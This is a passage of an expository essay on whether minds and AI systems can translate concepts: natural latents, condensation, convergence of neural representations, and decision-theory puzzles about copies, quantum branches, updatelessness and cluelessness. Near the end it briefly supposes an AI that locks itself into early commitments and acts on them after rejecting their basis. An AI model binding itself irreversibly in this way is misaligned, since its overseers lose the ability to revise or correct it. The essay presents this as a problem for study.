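| Whether the gas is above 20 degrees | No | Yes |

The complete state of the left region includes the temperature, but also a lot of irrelevant detail. If we know only that the gas is above 20 degrees, the two regions are still correlated, because a very hot left end would suggest a very hot right end.

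### Why a natural latent translates

The central result is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. To prove it, suppose that Λ mediates, R is redundant, and some value λ of Λ leaves it open whether R equals r. Let p be the probability that it does, so p is more than 0 and less than 1. Then f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) each equal r with probability p. Since X₁ and X₂ are independent given λ, so are these two functions, and therefore

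$$P\big(f_1(X_1)=r \text{ and } f_2(X_2)\neq r \mid \lambda\big) = p(1-p) > 0$$

But f₁ and f₂ always agree, so this probability must be zero. This contradiction means that Λ must determine R. For instance, if Bob's mediator gave a 50% chance that the gas was above 20 degrees, the answers from the two ends would conflict half the time.

Suppose that Alice's latent variable is natural. It is therefore redundant, and Bob's is a mediator, so Bob's variable determines hers. Alice can be sure of this without knowing anything else about how Bob explains the data.

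Among mediators, only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent variable, because once X₁ is known, being told it again gives no further information about X₂. He could also use X₂. If Alice's variable has to be a function of Bob's in both cases, it has to be a function of X₁ alone and also a function of X₂ alone, which makes it redundant.

The guarantee holds in one direction. Bob can recover the temperature from his description of every molecule on the left, but Alice cannot recover the molecules from the temperature. If both of them use natural latents, each one's variable determines the other's. Some variables that are not natural latents are also guaranteed to translate. "Above 20 degrees" is one, because it is redundant, but it could not serve as Alice's full explanation of the data.

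Wentworth and Lorell suggest two reasons why minds might converge on natural latents in practice. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, because every other mediator contains it. This gives a system that can pass on only limited information a reason to use it. A natural latent is also the largest redundant variable, which makes it useful to a system that cannot rely on any single input.

### Approximate cases and the coin

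Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the theorem allows for errors, measured in bits. Let ε_med be the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once Λ is known. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be the uncertainty about R that remains after seeing X₁ alone or X₂ alone. Then

$$H(R \mid \Lambda) \le \varepsilon_{med} + \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$$

where H(R | Λ) is the uncertainty about R for someone who knows Λ. When the conditions nearly hold, the translation nearly works.

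In the paper's example, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and thinks every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches. The majority in the first batch is approximately redundant, because the second batch nearly always has the same majority. On average, someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority, and nearly all of it comes from coins that are close to fair.

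Counting that error twice gives a bound of about 0.12 bits on the uncertainty that remains once the bias is known. But the first batch determines its own majority exactly, so one of the two errors is zero and the bound falls to 0.058 bits. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits, compared with one bit before Carol knows anything about the coin.

Carol's majority is not a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate. If 900 of the first 1,000 flips were heads, she should expect about 900 in the next 1,000, and "mostly heads" loses that information. Wentworth and Lorell expect the bias itself to be an approximate natural latent for repeated rolls of a die. However, a batch of 1,000 flips gives only an estimate of the bias. Rounding the bias to the nearest 25 percentage points would make the two batches agree nearly every time, but they would still share information about where in that range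 it lies. Finer rounding reduces this leftover information but makes the batches disagree more often.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, though they may disagree about other data. Newton's and Einstein's physics give nearly the same predictions for slow objects, so "mass" can be translated between them there, but the theorem doesn't determine which meaning of "mass" to keep at high speed. The same-predictions assumption is a problem for an AI that is valuable because it predicts better than people do. People most need a translation where the AI knows something they don't, and there its predictions may differ from theirs.

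The agents must also divide the data in the same way. To apply the theorem to the gas, Alice and Bob have to agree on what counts as the left region and the right region, so they need a small shared ontology before they start. Bob's latent variables must also explain all of the dependence between the two pieces of data, which a crude or mistaken model may fail to do.

Finally, there may be no natural latent to find. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ have some feature that always matches, and are otherwise independent. Suppose two neighbouring towns each have rain on half of all days, and their weather agrees on 80% of days. All four combinations occur, so the only feature that always matches is a constant, which doesn't explain why the towns tend to agree. Wentworth and Lorell say that interesting natural latents are usually approximate. Comparing long stretches of data instead of single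 days can help, because weak evidence from many days may add up to a reliable estimate of something the towns share, such as their climate.

The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that anyone can find it or compute it quickly. Bob's variable might be a scrambled record of every molecule in the left region. That record would determine the temperature, but an examiner would have to unscramble it first. As Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge, to communicate, people and machines would have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

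### Are the things people value natural latents?

The conditions for a natural latent concern how pieces of data depend on one another, not what people care about. Showing that people's values are about natural latents therefore takes a further argument, and two of the features that Wentworth listed in 2020 make this harder. Some things people value don't exist, such as happy ghosts. Other values depend on what is happening inside things that look the same, such as whether a smiling face shows joy or a fixed grin.

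If someone hides her unhappiness perfectly, it is not redundant across anything other people can see. A defender of the hypothesis could choose different data, such as how she sleeps, what she remembers and how her brain responds. Her mood may affect all of these, and an observer with access to them might find that happiness is a natural latent after all. This is plausible for lasting moods that affect much of a person's life. It is less plausible for a brief private pain that leaves few traces, though people care about that too.

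Even a perfect translation may not settle what something is worth. Let X₁ and X₂ be laboratory tests that identify the mineral in each half of the jade buyer's stone. "Nephrite, jadeite or glass" is a natural latent, because either test identifies the mineral and nothing else connects the halves. "Jade or glass" is redundant but does not mediate, because two halves of a jade stone are always the same kind of jade. By the theorem, the new category determines the old one, so the buyer can work out exactly which stones her word "jade" covered, but she would still have to decide what each mineral is worth to her.

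Demski, replying to the 2020 essay, questioned whether a general method for matching models was the right goal. He argued that how to handle a concept that turns out to refer to nothing depends partly on what the person wants, so designers shouldn't impose an answer. He added that an AI might have all of someone's values right and still make plans she has good reason to distrust, for example if it believes the moon is made of blue cheese and she doesn't. Demski would have the AI learn how people think they should revise their concepts, and use beliefs they would endorse on reflection. This suits cases like the magistrate's witches better than a matching rule does. But people may disagree about which revisions to endorse, and someone facing a wholly new ontology may have no settled view for the AI to learn.

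### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, has a similar aim but deals with many concepts at once. Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains it with an information desk where clerks look up answers in notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions together, the clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of them. A good set of notebooks minimizes the amount of text fetched, whichever questions the visitor asks.

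Ordinary compression makes the whole record as short as possible, but a clerk may then have to unpack all of it to answer any question. Under condensation, an arrangement scores better when each shared fact has its own notebook. If two subjects both need differential equations, it is better to put the equations in one notebook tagged for both.

*Elementary Condensation* (2026) works through a small case. A fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools. Three words are then chosen independently, each from the same two options for that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". The topic carries one bit and each choice of word carries another, for a total of four. The table gives the number of bits a clerk must fetch to answer different questions.

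| Arrangement | Word 1 | Words 1 and 2 | Words 2 and 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word in its own notebook | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Topic shared by words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Topic shared by all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

The last row equals the true information in each answer, so no arrangement can do better. In general, if Λ_A is the notebook with the set of tags A, and X_S is the set of answers to the questions in S, then

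$$\sum_{A \cap S \neq \varnothing} H(\Lambda_A \mid \text{notebooks with more tags than } A) \ \ge\ H(X_S)$$

Here "more tags" means all the tags in A and at least one other. A condensation is perfect when the two sides are equal for every set of questions. Eisenstat proved that, given any two perfect condensations of the same data, a notebook taken together with all the broader ones above it can be worked out from the corresponding notebooks in the other condensation. If the condensations are nearly perfect, this holds approximately.

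Under Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee, Alice's natural latent translates however wastefully Bob explains the data, as long as his variables mediate between its parts. Condensation requires both Alice and Bob to organise their concepts efficiently. In return, they can match a whole system of concepts, including those that connect only some parts of the data, whereas a natural latent is a single variable common to all the parts. Both theories start from an agreed list of data or questions, so neither explains how two minds with nothing in common would begin to match concepts.

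Perfect condensation isn't always possible, even approximately. Suppose two people each toss a fair coin, and a lamp lights up if the coins differ. Any two of the three facts are unrelated, but together they determine the third, so there are two bits in total. To answer every question by reading no more bits than the answer contains, we would need a separate one-bit notebook for each pair of facts, which makes three bits, one more than the system contains. Demski adds that the theory ignores the computation needed to get an answer from the notebooks, and that its rule for fetching them is rather artificial.

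Eisenstat (2026), in *Research Directions in Condensation*, also looks for conditions that hold for interesting data and still guarantee agreement. One of his examples uses biased dice. Each observation is the sum of rolls from a few of the dice, and the biases are the concepts that a good condensation would recover. He considers this example somewhat artificial. In a picture of a tree, a large branch may help to reveal the tree's overall shape as well as its own, and his current conditions don't handle concepts of such similar sizes well. For some data, he expects each concept in one system to correspond to a few in the other, instead of just one.

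*Elementary Condensation* also applied the score to small language models, including GPT-2 small. It compared sparse autoencoders, which find rarely active features, with principal component analysis (PCA), an older method that finds the directions of largest variation. On artificial data with rare yes-or-no concepts, the autoencoder got 86% of the way to the best score. PCA did better on a task where the shared concept was which of 50 words had come first, because the autoencoder used up its features on single words. The score therefore depends on whether a method suits the shape of the concepts. The experiment did not test whether two well-scoring systems find the same concepts, which is the claim that matters for translation. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) proposes another formal definition of concepts that agents can revise and compare, prompted by cases such as the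 decision that Pluto is no longer a planet.

### Do trained networks converge?

Researchers have also looked for convergence in existing AI models. Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that neural networks trained on different kinds of data "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality". They compared language models with vision models, using pictures paired with texts. Each network turns an item into a long list of numbers, which gives the item's position in a space. If two networks organise the world alike, pictures that are close together in the vision model's space should have texts that are close together in the language model's space.

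One measure finds the k nearest neighbours of each picture and of its text, and calculates the share they have in common:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}$$

Here n is the number of items, and N_X(i) and N_Y(i) are the neighbours of item i in the two networks. Other measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the two spaces as a whole. Huh and colleagues found that more capable models were more alike on both kinds of measure.

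*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that size alone can produce some of this trend. Networks that represent each input with a longer list of numbers score higher on measures like CKA, even when they have nothing in common. Deeper networks also score higher, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 30 layers each give 900 comparisons, any of which could score high by chance.

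To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the texts so that they no longer matched the pictures, then repeated the procedure, including the search for the best layers. They counted a real score only if it exceeded nearly all the scores from shuffled texts. They applied this test to 1,024 picture-and-text pairs and 204 pairings of a language model with a vision model. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to vision models.

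| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA, whole space | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance, whole space | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of nearest neighbours | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them or the overall shape of the space. They found the same pattern for video and language.

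*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) disputes part of that conclusion because the comparison changed two things at once. The neighbour measure was local and ignored exact distances, while the other measures were global and depended on numerical relations. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that also ignores exact distances. It connects all 1,024 items with the shortest possible network of links, separately for each model, and counts how many of the 1,023 links the two models share.

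On this measure too, all 204 pairings matched better than chance, and larger models generally matched better. The researchers then gave less credit to a shared link or neighbour when its length differed between the two models. When a 10% difference removed about 60% of the credit, the average local score fell to 39.2% of its original level and the global score to 34.9%. When a 1% difference removed about as much, they fell to 5.8% and 5.5%. A stricter test always lowers the scores, but here the advantage of larger models also faded. Models increasingly match in which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less in how closely those items are related.

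This is evidence for shared structure, but weaker than what the theorems guarantee. Two networks could both place jade near jade and glass near glass while only one distinguished nephrite from jadeite. A high average overlap therefore does not show that a particular concept in one network has a counterpart in the other.

### Shared world or shared data

Convergence might reflect the world or what the networks have in common. Gröger and colleagues note that earlier work attributes it to the data, the scale of the models and the training objectives. People wrote the texts that language models learn from and chose what to photograph. Some of the vision models, those in the CLIP family, also learned from captions. Shuffling the texts removes agreement due to chance, but it cannot separate agreement about the world from agreement that comes from how people describe it.

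*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on more philosophical grounds that such statistical comparisons cannot solve the "disjunction problem". If an internal state responds to both jade and green glass, it might represent jade and sometimes be wrong, or it might represent "jade or green glass" and always be right. Even a perfect match between two networks would not settle which. The paper suggests looking at how a system uses a representation in its tasks. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align across different kinds of data, but argues that there is no good reason to explain this by convergence on an underlying reality.

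There is also evidence of lasting differences between models. Conklin and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Is Forgetting; LLM Training as Lossy Compression* that openly available language models compress information differently, probably because their data and training methods differ.

Shared human data gives machines some help in understanding human goals. A language model can learn what people mean by "ghost" from their writing, though no natural latent in the world corresponds to it. Understanding is harder to achieve when a system forms concepts from other sources, such as its own experiments. The orbit transformers of Liu and colleagues had no human text to learn from, and only some of them developed a concept of force.

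## Since 2023: uncertainty about what a choice is and who makes it

Alice and Bob could use all the same concepts to describe their data and still disagree about a bet, if Alice thinks of herself as one body and Bob thinks of himself as a program running in several places. They disagree about the categories of decision theory itself, such as "agent", "state" and "outcome". Philosophers have argued about some of these categories for decades. Since 2023, researchers studying how very capable AI systems might bargain with one another have treated questions about them as practical problems, because such a system could act on its answer and be unable to undo the result.

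### One body or every copy

Suppose a program runs on two computers that cannot communicate. Each copy can take 1 for itself or give 3 to the other. The copies have the same code and input, so they will do the same thing.

If the agent is one body, it should take, because taking adds 1 to its own total and giving adds nothing, whatever the other copy does. If the agent is the program, both copies must make the same choice. They get 1 each if both take and 3 each if both give, so the program should give.

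Watching the copies would not show which view is right. If both give, each gets 3, but a supporter of the one-body view can still say that either would have got 4 by taking. A copy that assigns the program view a probability above one third should give, because giving earns it 2 more than taking if that view is right and 1 less if it is wrong. But it is hard to say what evidence could change that probability.

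Yudkowsky and Soares developed the program view as functional decision theory, in which an agent asks which output of its decision procedure would have the best results. A copy that is going to take must therefore work out what would happen if it gave instead. *On Functional Decision Theory* objects that this means supposing a mathematical function had an output it does not have, which is like supposing that 7 × 9 is 42. Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to calculate what would follow from such a supposition, which remains the theory's main open question.

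It is also unclear which programs count as copies. In *Clarifying 'wisdom'*, an essay on what advanced AI systems should think about before making irreversible decisions, Anthony DiGiovanni (2025) points out that two AIs can accept the same decision theory but use different procedures to approximate it. In acausal trade, agents who cannot affect one another cooperate because each reasons about what the other will do. Such differences matter there because an agent that counts only exact copies of itself will find few partners.

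### Quantum branches

According to the many-worlds interpretation, which the physicist Hugh Everett proposed in 1957, every possible outcome of a quantum measurement happens, each in its own branch of the universe. Quantum theory gives each branch a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The Born rule, the standard rule for probabilities in quantum mechanics, uses these weights as the probabilities of the outcomes.

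Suppose a measurement has two outcomes, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Bet A pays 1 on the first outcome, and bet B pays 5 on the second.

| | First outcome (0.9) | Second outcome (0.1) | Average by weight | Average over two equal branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Bet B | 0 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

A gambler who thinks only one outcome will happen can treat the weights as probabilities and take A. A gambler who accepts many worlds is certain that both will happen. She will have a successor in each branch, and has to decide how much each successor's winnings count. She takes A if she goes by the branches' weights, and B if she counts the branches equally.

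Past experiments give her a reason not to base her expectations on counting branches. If each measurement makes two branches, ten measurements make 1,024. The first outcome occurs at least nine times in only 11 of these branches, but those 11 have 74% of the total weight. As *The Everett Interpretation* (2021) notes, when the weights are very unequal, only a tiny minority of branches have records that fit the Born rule. Physicists' records do fit it, so someone who counts branches must believe she lives in a very unusual one.

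The philosopher David Wallace replies to branch counters that branches have no definite number. They form as a measuring device disturbs its surroundings, and how many there are depends on how finely one describes the result. Suppose a closer description divides the first outcome into 20 branches and leaves the second as one. By counting, A is then worth 20/21, or 0.95, and B is worth 5/21, or 0.24, so A now comes out ahead. If instead the second outcome divides into 20, B is ahead again, by 4.76 to 0.05. Weighting gives the same answer under every description, because the 20 parts of the first outcome still have a total weight of 0.9.

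*Everett and the Born Rule* (2008), which criticizes this reply, reports a stronger version held by Wallace, David Deutsch and Simon Saunders. They hold that a rational gambler should ignore the number of branches because it is very large, possibly infinite, and fluctuates rapidly before, during and after the measurement. The paper answers that in some situations she might still expect the two outcomes to have equally many branches, at least on average over many measurements. Counting branches would then give a definite verdict, which in the example would be B.

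If the number of branches means nothing, it is also odd to say that there are many worlds. *Branch-counting in the Everett Interpretation of quantum mechanics* (2022) responds by proposing to count only branches of equal amplitude, and so of equal weight. In the example, the first outcome makes nine branches of weight 0.1 and the second makes one, so A is worth 0.9 and B 0.5, as under the Born rule. The ratio stays nine to one however small the branches are. This method gives meaning to talk about numbers of worlds, but it will not persuade someone who doubts that weight matters, because it uses weight to decide what counts as one branch.

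Hilary Greaves and other philosophers hold that the weights measure how much an agent should care about each branch. On this view the gambler is not uncertain about anything, and the 0.9 tells her how much to favour the successor who sees the first outcome. Like Yudkowsky's rescue of heat, this lets her keep her ordinary choices after learning that probability was not what she thought. The view is more convincing for a selfish gambler than for an altruist, who may ask why a toothache should matter less in a low-weight branch when it hurts just as much. But an altruist who counted branches instead could make a good result count for more by running further quantum measurements after it.

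If the gambler remains unsure but gives counting a probability above one sixth, B has the higher expected value, assuming that the two counted branches share a total importance of 1. If she instead thinks each branch deserves full concern, B is worth 5 and A is worth 1 under counting, and B has the higher expected value at any probability above one eleventh. Neither view provides a way to convert its units into the other's.

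### Observers in an infinite universe

Counting fails in an infinite universe for a simpler reason. Suppose there are infinitely many happy observers and infinitely many unhappy ones. If we list them alternately, half are happy. If we list two happy observers for every unhappy one, two thirds are, although both lists include everybody. Making one more observer happy also leaves both totals infinite. An agent who wants her choices to make a difference therefore needs a way to weight observers, which physicists and philosophers call a measure.

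Under a proposal called UDASSA, an observer's weight depends on the length of the computer program that could pick her out, and each extra bit halves the weight. Suppose an agent can help either one observer whose program is 100 bits long or 1,000 observers whose programs are each 110 bits long. Each of the 1,000 has 1/1,024 of the first observer's weight, so together they count for slightly less than she does. If another programming language shortened their programs by one bit but not hers, they would count for nearly twice as much as she does.

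DiGiovanni suggests that UDASSA appeals to people who think the world is ultimately made of computational structures. Someone who thinks it is ultimately made of physical things has little reason to care less about a person who is hard to describe. In an extreme version of the mathematical view, every consistent structure exists, and so does every possible life. No act could then create or prevent a life, and the weights alone would have to explain why helping is better than harming. Physics may rule out some ontologies. For example, DiGiovanni thinks Einstein's work makes it hard to deny that the past and future are as real as the present. But he doubts that observation can settle the whole question.

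The difficulty also appears with finite numbers. Suppose an experimenter tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads and 99 people if it lands tails. Each person wakes in an identical room and has to say how likely it is that the coin landed tails. Some philosophers would answer 50% and others 99%. Repeating the experiment many times doesn't settle the question, because tails comes up on half the tosses but 99% of the people wake after tails. The two sides disagree about whether to score the answers by tosses or by people.

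### Mistakes that no observation reveals

DiGiovanni calls ideas of this sort "wisdom concepts". People's views about a wisdom concept affect what they would count as a catastrophic mistake, but there is no clear objective test of which view is more correct. His examples include ontology, decision theory, the standards for rational belief, and how to allow for possibilities nobody has thought of.

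The agent that took an alternating coin to be fair could have found its error by counting the switches, but no such test exists for a wisdom concept. Suppose two AIs predict every quantum experiment equally well, but one values branches by their weight and the other by their number. No forecasting test could distinguish them. An examiner could find out which view each AI holds by offering it bets A and B. The results of the bets would not show which AI was mistaken, though, because both knew in advance what would happen in each branch.

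DiGiovanni imagines two copies of an AI that excels at every task with clear feedback. The first copy puts the probability that certain distant superintelligences make decisions as it does at 0.213. When the second asks why it trusts the principles behind this number, the first answers that they have worked well in many other settings. The second objects that those same principles define what counts as working well. A weather forecaster's record supports her next forecast because it can be checked against the weather, as her earlier ones were, but there may never be a way to check the 0.213.

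An AI's good record in testable fields is probably some evidence that it will reason well about philosophy. An AI that notices hidden assumptions in mathematics is likely to notice them in philosophy too, and argument can eliminate some views, as Wallace's reply does with the simplest form of branch counting. But careful reasoners may still be left with several consistent views, and a record of correct predictions does not determine which one to accept. DiGiovanni regards it as an open question how far an AI that is capable in testable fields and wishes not to disempower people would also have the attitudes that people would endorse in other fields.

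He also describes an AI that locks in its early views. It commits itself to doing whatever a maximally wise version of itself would have wanted at the outset, and defines "maximally wise" as having its present hypotheses, ontology and principles for setting priors, the probabilities it starts from before seeing evidence. Unlike AIXI-atomic, which could never change its mind about indivisible atoms, this AI later rejects Bayesian reasoning and stops thinking in terms of priors, but its commitment still obliges it to act on them.

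### Commitments and new possibilities

An AI might bind itself in this way because commitments can benefit it. *Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare the other to swerve. One driver, the predictor, moves first but knows in advance how the other, Alice, will respond. Alice gets 0 if the predictor swerves and she dares, −1 if the predictor dares and she swerves, and −10 if both dare and crash.

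Once the predictor has dared, Alice does better to swerve. But if she would dare anyway, the predictor foresees this and swerves, and she gets 0. An updateless agent follows the plan that was best from its starting point, even when later events make the plan look bad, so Alice plans to dare.

Suppose there are also "crazy" predictors, who dare no matter what Alice plans, and that she has never considered that they might exist. Let p be the probability she should have given them at the start.

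| Alice's plan if the other driver dares | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy one | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare | 0 | −10 | −10p |
| Swerve | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Swerving is the better plan if p is above 1/10. Alice sees the other driver dare, and the possibility of a crazy predictor occurs to her for the first time. If she is closed-minded, she ignores it and dares as planned. If she is open-minded, she asks what probability she should have given it at the start and switches to the best plan given that probability. She replaces her prior instead of conditionalising on what she has seen. With a prior of one half, daring scores −5 and swerving −1, so she swerves.

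A normal predictor can exploit this by daring so that Alice thinks of crazy predictors. She then swerves and gets −1, when a closed-minded driver would have got 0. Macé and colleagues show that no policy can always be both the best by the revised prior and safe from such tricks. They would accept the exploitation, which is reasonable when p is one half, since open-mindedness lowers Alice's payoff by 1 against a normal predictor and raises it by 9 against a crazy one.

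In the discussion of *Open-minded updatelessness*, a reader objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. One of the researchers replied that the open-minded agent gives up no expected value when judged by the prior it now thinks it should have had. The reply answers the objection if the set of opponents is fixed, but it is less convincing if opponents choose whom to challenge, because a driver known to be open-minded may attract more predictors who want to exploit her. Macé and colleagues accept that an agent might then have a reason to make itself closed-minded, and leave the question to later work.

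Closed-mindedness can also make an agent easier to exploit. In an example based on one of DiGiovanni's, Bob proposes how to divide 10 between himself and Alice, and neither gets anything if she refuses. To avoid conflict, she commits to accepting anything above 2, so Bob offers her barely more than that. She had not thought of accepting low offers only some of the time. If she accepted an offer of 3 70% of the time, Bob would average 4.9 by making that offer, less than the 5 he could get by offering an equal share.

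*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski 2024) begins with a case in which sticking to the original prior looks worse and worse for an agent following updateless decision theory (UDT). A being called Omega tosses a coin. On one outcome, Omega asks the agent for money, say 100. On the other, it gives the agent a larger sum, say 10,000, if it predicts that the agent would have paid when asked. Before the toss, a plan to pay is worth 4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays even after the coin has gone against it. The next week, Omega returns with the same request about the same coin. The prior is still one half, so the agent should pay again, and could keep paying for as long as Omega asks.

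A prior can be at fault because it left out a possibility, such as crazy predictors, or because the principles behind it were poor. In a comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, one of the researchers who proposed open-minded updatelessness says they meant it to allow revision for either reason. DiGiovanni would go further and allow any revision that a maximally wise version of the agent would endorse. This would release the AI that had stopped believing in priors, unless it had defined wisdom in terms of them. He admits nobody knows how to specify such a rule properly.

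### Acts whose effects cannot be compared

Unawareness causes a different problem for an impartial altruist, someone who wants to do the most good for everyone, including people in the distant future. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, argues from three premises that such a person has no impartial reason to prefer any act to any other:

- To prefer act A to act B for its consequences, she needs grounds to expect that an idealised version of herself, able to add up every consequence, would give A the higher expected value.
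- If her understanding of the consequences is too coarse, she has no such grounds.
- Everyone's understanding of the total consequences of their acts is that coarse.

*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (DiGiovanni, 2025) gives two main reasons for the third premise, which is about the world. First, people notice possibilities that interest them or that their friends discuss, not a random sample, so the possibilities they know about are a poor guide to the rest. Second, the possibilities they know about are too broad. "Misaligned AI takes over" covers futures in which people keep 1% of the resources within reach and futures in which they keep nothing. The jade buyer, by contrast, could at least list two minerals and say how common each was.

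DiGiovanni therefore gives each act a set of expected values, one for every reasonable way of filling in the details, and calls one act better than another only if it scores higher in every case. His main example is research on keeping untrusted AI systems under control. He guesses that this work would change the chance of a lasting future under benevolent human values by somewhere between −0.005 and +0.01. The change could be negative because the work might also speed up AI development or make companies complacent. If such a future is worth 1 and all others are worth 0, the value of the research has the same range, so the research is neither better nor worse than doing nothing. He says he made up the numbers and nobody has better-founded ones. He quotes Greaves and William MacAskill, who think no reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which efforts to reduce AI risk save only 0.001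 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how badly such efforts could backfire.

Some critics reply that unknown good and bad effects should cancel out. DiGiovanni answers that not knowing whether the effects are good or bad overall is no reason to treat them as exactly equal, and that any new discovery would make them unequal. Others point out that people are also unaware of many things in everyday decisions and manage well enough. He answers that people understand how everyday plans work and have seen similar ones succeed, whereas altruists keep finding considerations that reverse their view of what helps the world. This difference is real, but the boundary between the two kinds of decision remains vague.

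In August 2026 an online forum of the effective altruism movement ran a competition for critiques of the argument. It drew 76 essays, according to Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*. Elliott Thornley won with an argument that uses randomisation. Suppose an altruist has no idea whether some claim X is true, so that her set of reasonable probabilities p for X runs from below 1% to above 99%. She can save 100 lives if X is true, save 100 lives if X is false, or save one life for certain. By DiGiovanni's rule, neither gamble is better than saving one life, since each might save fewer than one on average. But she can toss a fair coin to decide which gamble to take, and the expected number of lives saved is then

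$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 100p + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 100(1-p) = 50$$

This is the same whatever p is, so the coin toss is better than saving one life on every reasonable view. In this case at least, she has an impartial reason to prefer one act to another, even if DiGiovanni's three premises are true.

More generally, Thornley recommends avoiding acts that are not best on any reasonable view, and choosing one that is uniquely best on at least one. Jesse Clifton, one of the judges, thought that being best on one view was very weak support for an act, because the same act may be terrible on another. For example, working for a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one view, while leaving to campaign for a pause is best on another. Clifton also doubted that people could tell which acts pass the test. Thornley's argument refutes the claim that no preference is ever justified, but it is of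 limited help with choices like the one in Clifton's example.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, proposed that preferences should come in degrees. One of his measures divides the distance between the midpoints of two acts' ranges by the sum of half their widths. Comparing the research on controlling AI with doing nothing gives 0.0025 ÷ 0.0075, or one third, which mildly favours the research. But if the lower end of the range were −0.01 instead of −0.005, the result would be zero. Clifton similarly objected that the limits of such ranges are hopelessly fuzzy in practice.

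The other second-prize essay defended a form of bracketing, which means setting aside the effects one is clueless about and deciding by the rest. Here, the altruist asks which option would be better for each individual and ignores individuals for whom she cannot tell. Andreas Mogensen, another judge, objected that the answer depends on how we pick out individuals. If we invent a name for whoever would end up at a certain level of welfare under one option, we may be certain that the person with that name would do worse under the other. DiGiovanni praised the approach but doubted that it would guide many choices, since even a donation to prevent malaria seems likely to be good for some future people and bad for others.

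An altruist might try to learn more. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* asks why no strategy for learning should be better justified than doing nothing, given that learning works in much the same way in many fields. But efforts to learn can also do harm, and nobody knows whether there will be enough time to benefit from them. In *A case for ignoring unawareness*, Toby Crisford considers acting as if the argument for cluelessness were wrong, since if it is right, no act is better than another. That follows only for someone who cares about nothing except the total good. DiGiovanni points out that people also value honesty and compassion, which can guide their choice if impartial reasons don't favor any act.

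The judges, who included DiGiovanni, reported that their minds had "not been significantly changed" and did not award a special prize of up to $50,000. Their verdict is weak evidence that DiGiovanni's argument is sound, because he was judging replies to it.

### Leaving the questions to later agents

People could put off all of these questions until wiser agents, human or artificial, can answer them. Many of the decisions, such as whether to attempt acausal trade, can wait, and later thinkers will have more time and knowledge. Suppose a decision is worth 100 if people make it by the right standards and nothing otherwise, and they now have a 60% chance of using the right ones. If waiting raised that chance to 90% but reduced the decision's value by a fifth, it would still be worthwhile, because the expected value would rise from 60 to 0.9 × 80 = 72.

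The calculation depends on the 90% figure, which is itself a judgement about what kind of reflection leads to the right standards. As with Steele and Stefánsson's reflection principle, people have to be able to trust those who decide later. DiGiovanni's main objection to leaving everything for later is that the first AIs to take on these questions will start from particular attitudes and influence their successors. If those attitudes are bad, more thinking may only develop them further. Handing the questions to simulated copies of people would not avoid this, because someone would have to choose which people to copy.

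Competing agents may also be unable to wait. In an ordinary game of Chicken, the first driver to throw out her steering wheel wins, so each has a reason to commit before she has thought carefully. Macé and colleagues worry that early AI systems could face the same pressure.

None of this requires people to settle the ontology of branches or observers before they build advanced AI, nor does DiGiovanni ask them to. He leaves open how much of this work they need to do first. There is a good case for delay when a decision is irreversible and waiting does little harm. In the meantime, people would still have to decide which commitments an AI may make and how it may revise them. The AI that came to reject priors would have avoided its trap if it had left "maximally wise" undefined until it knew more. But when a promise contains an undefined term, others can't easily predict what the AI will do,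 and in Chicken a commitment is useful only if the other driver can predict what the committed driver will do.
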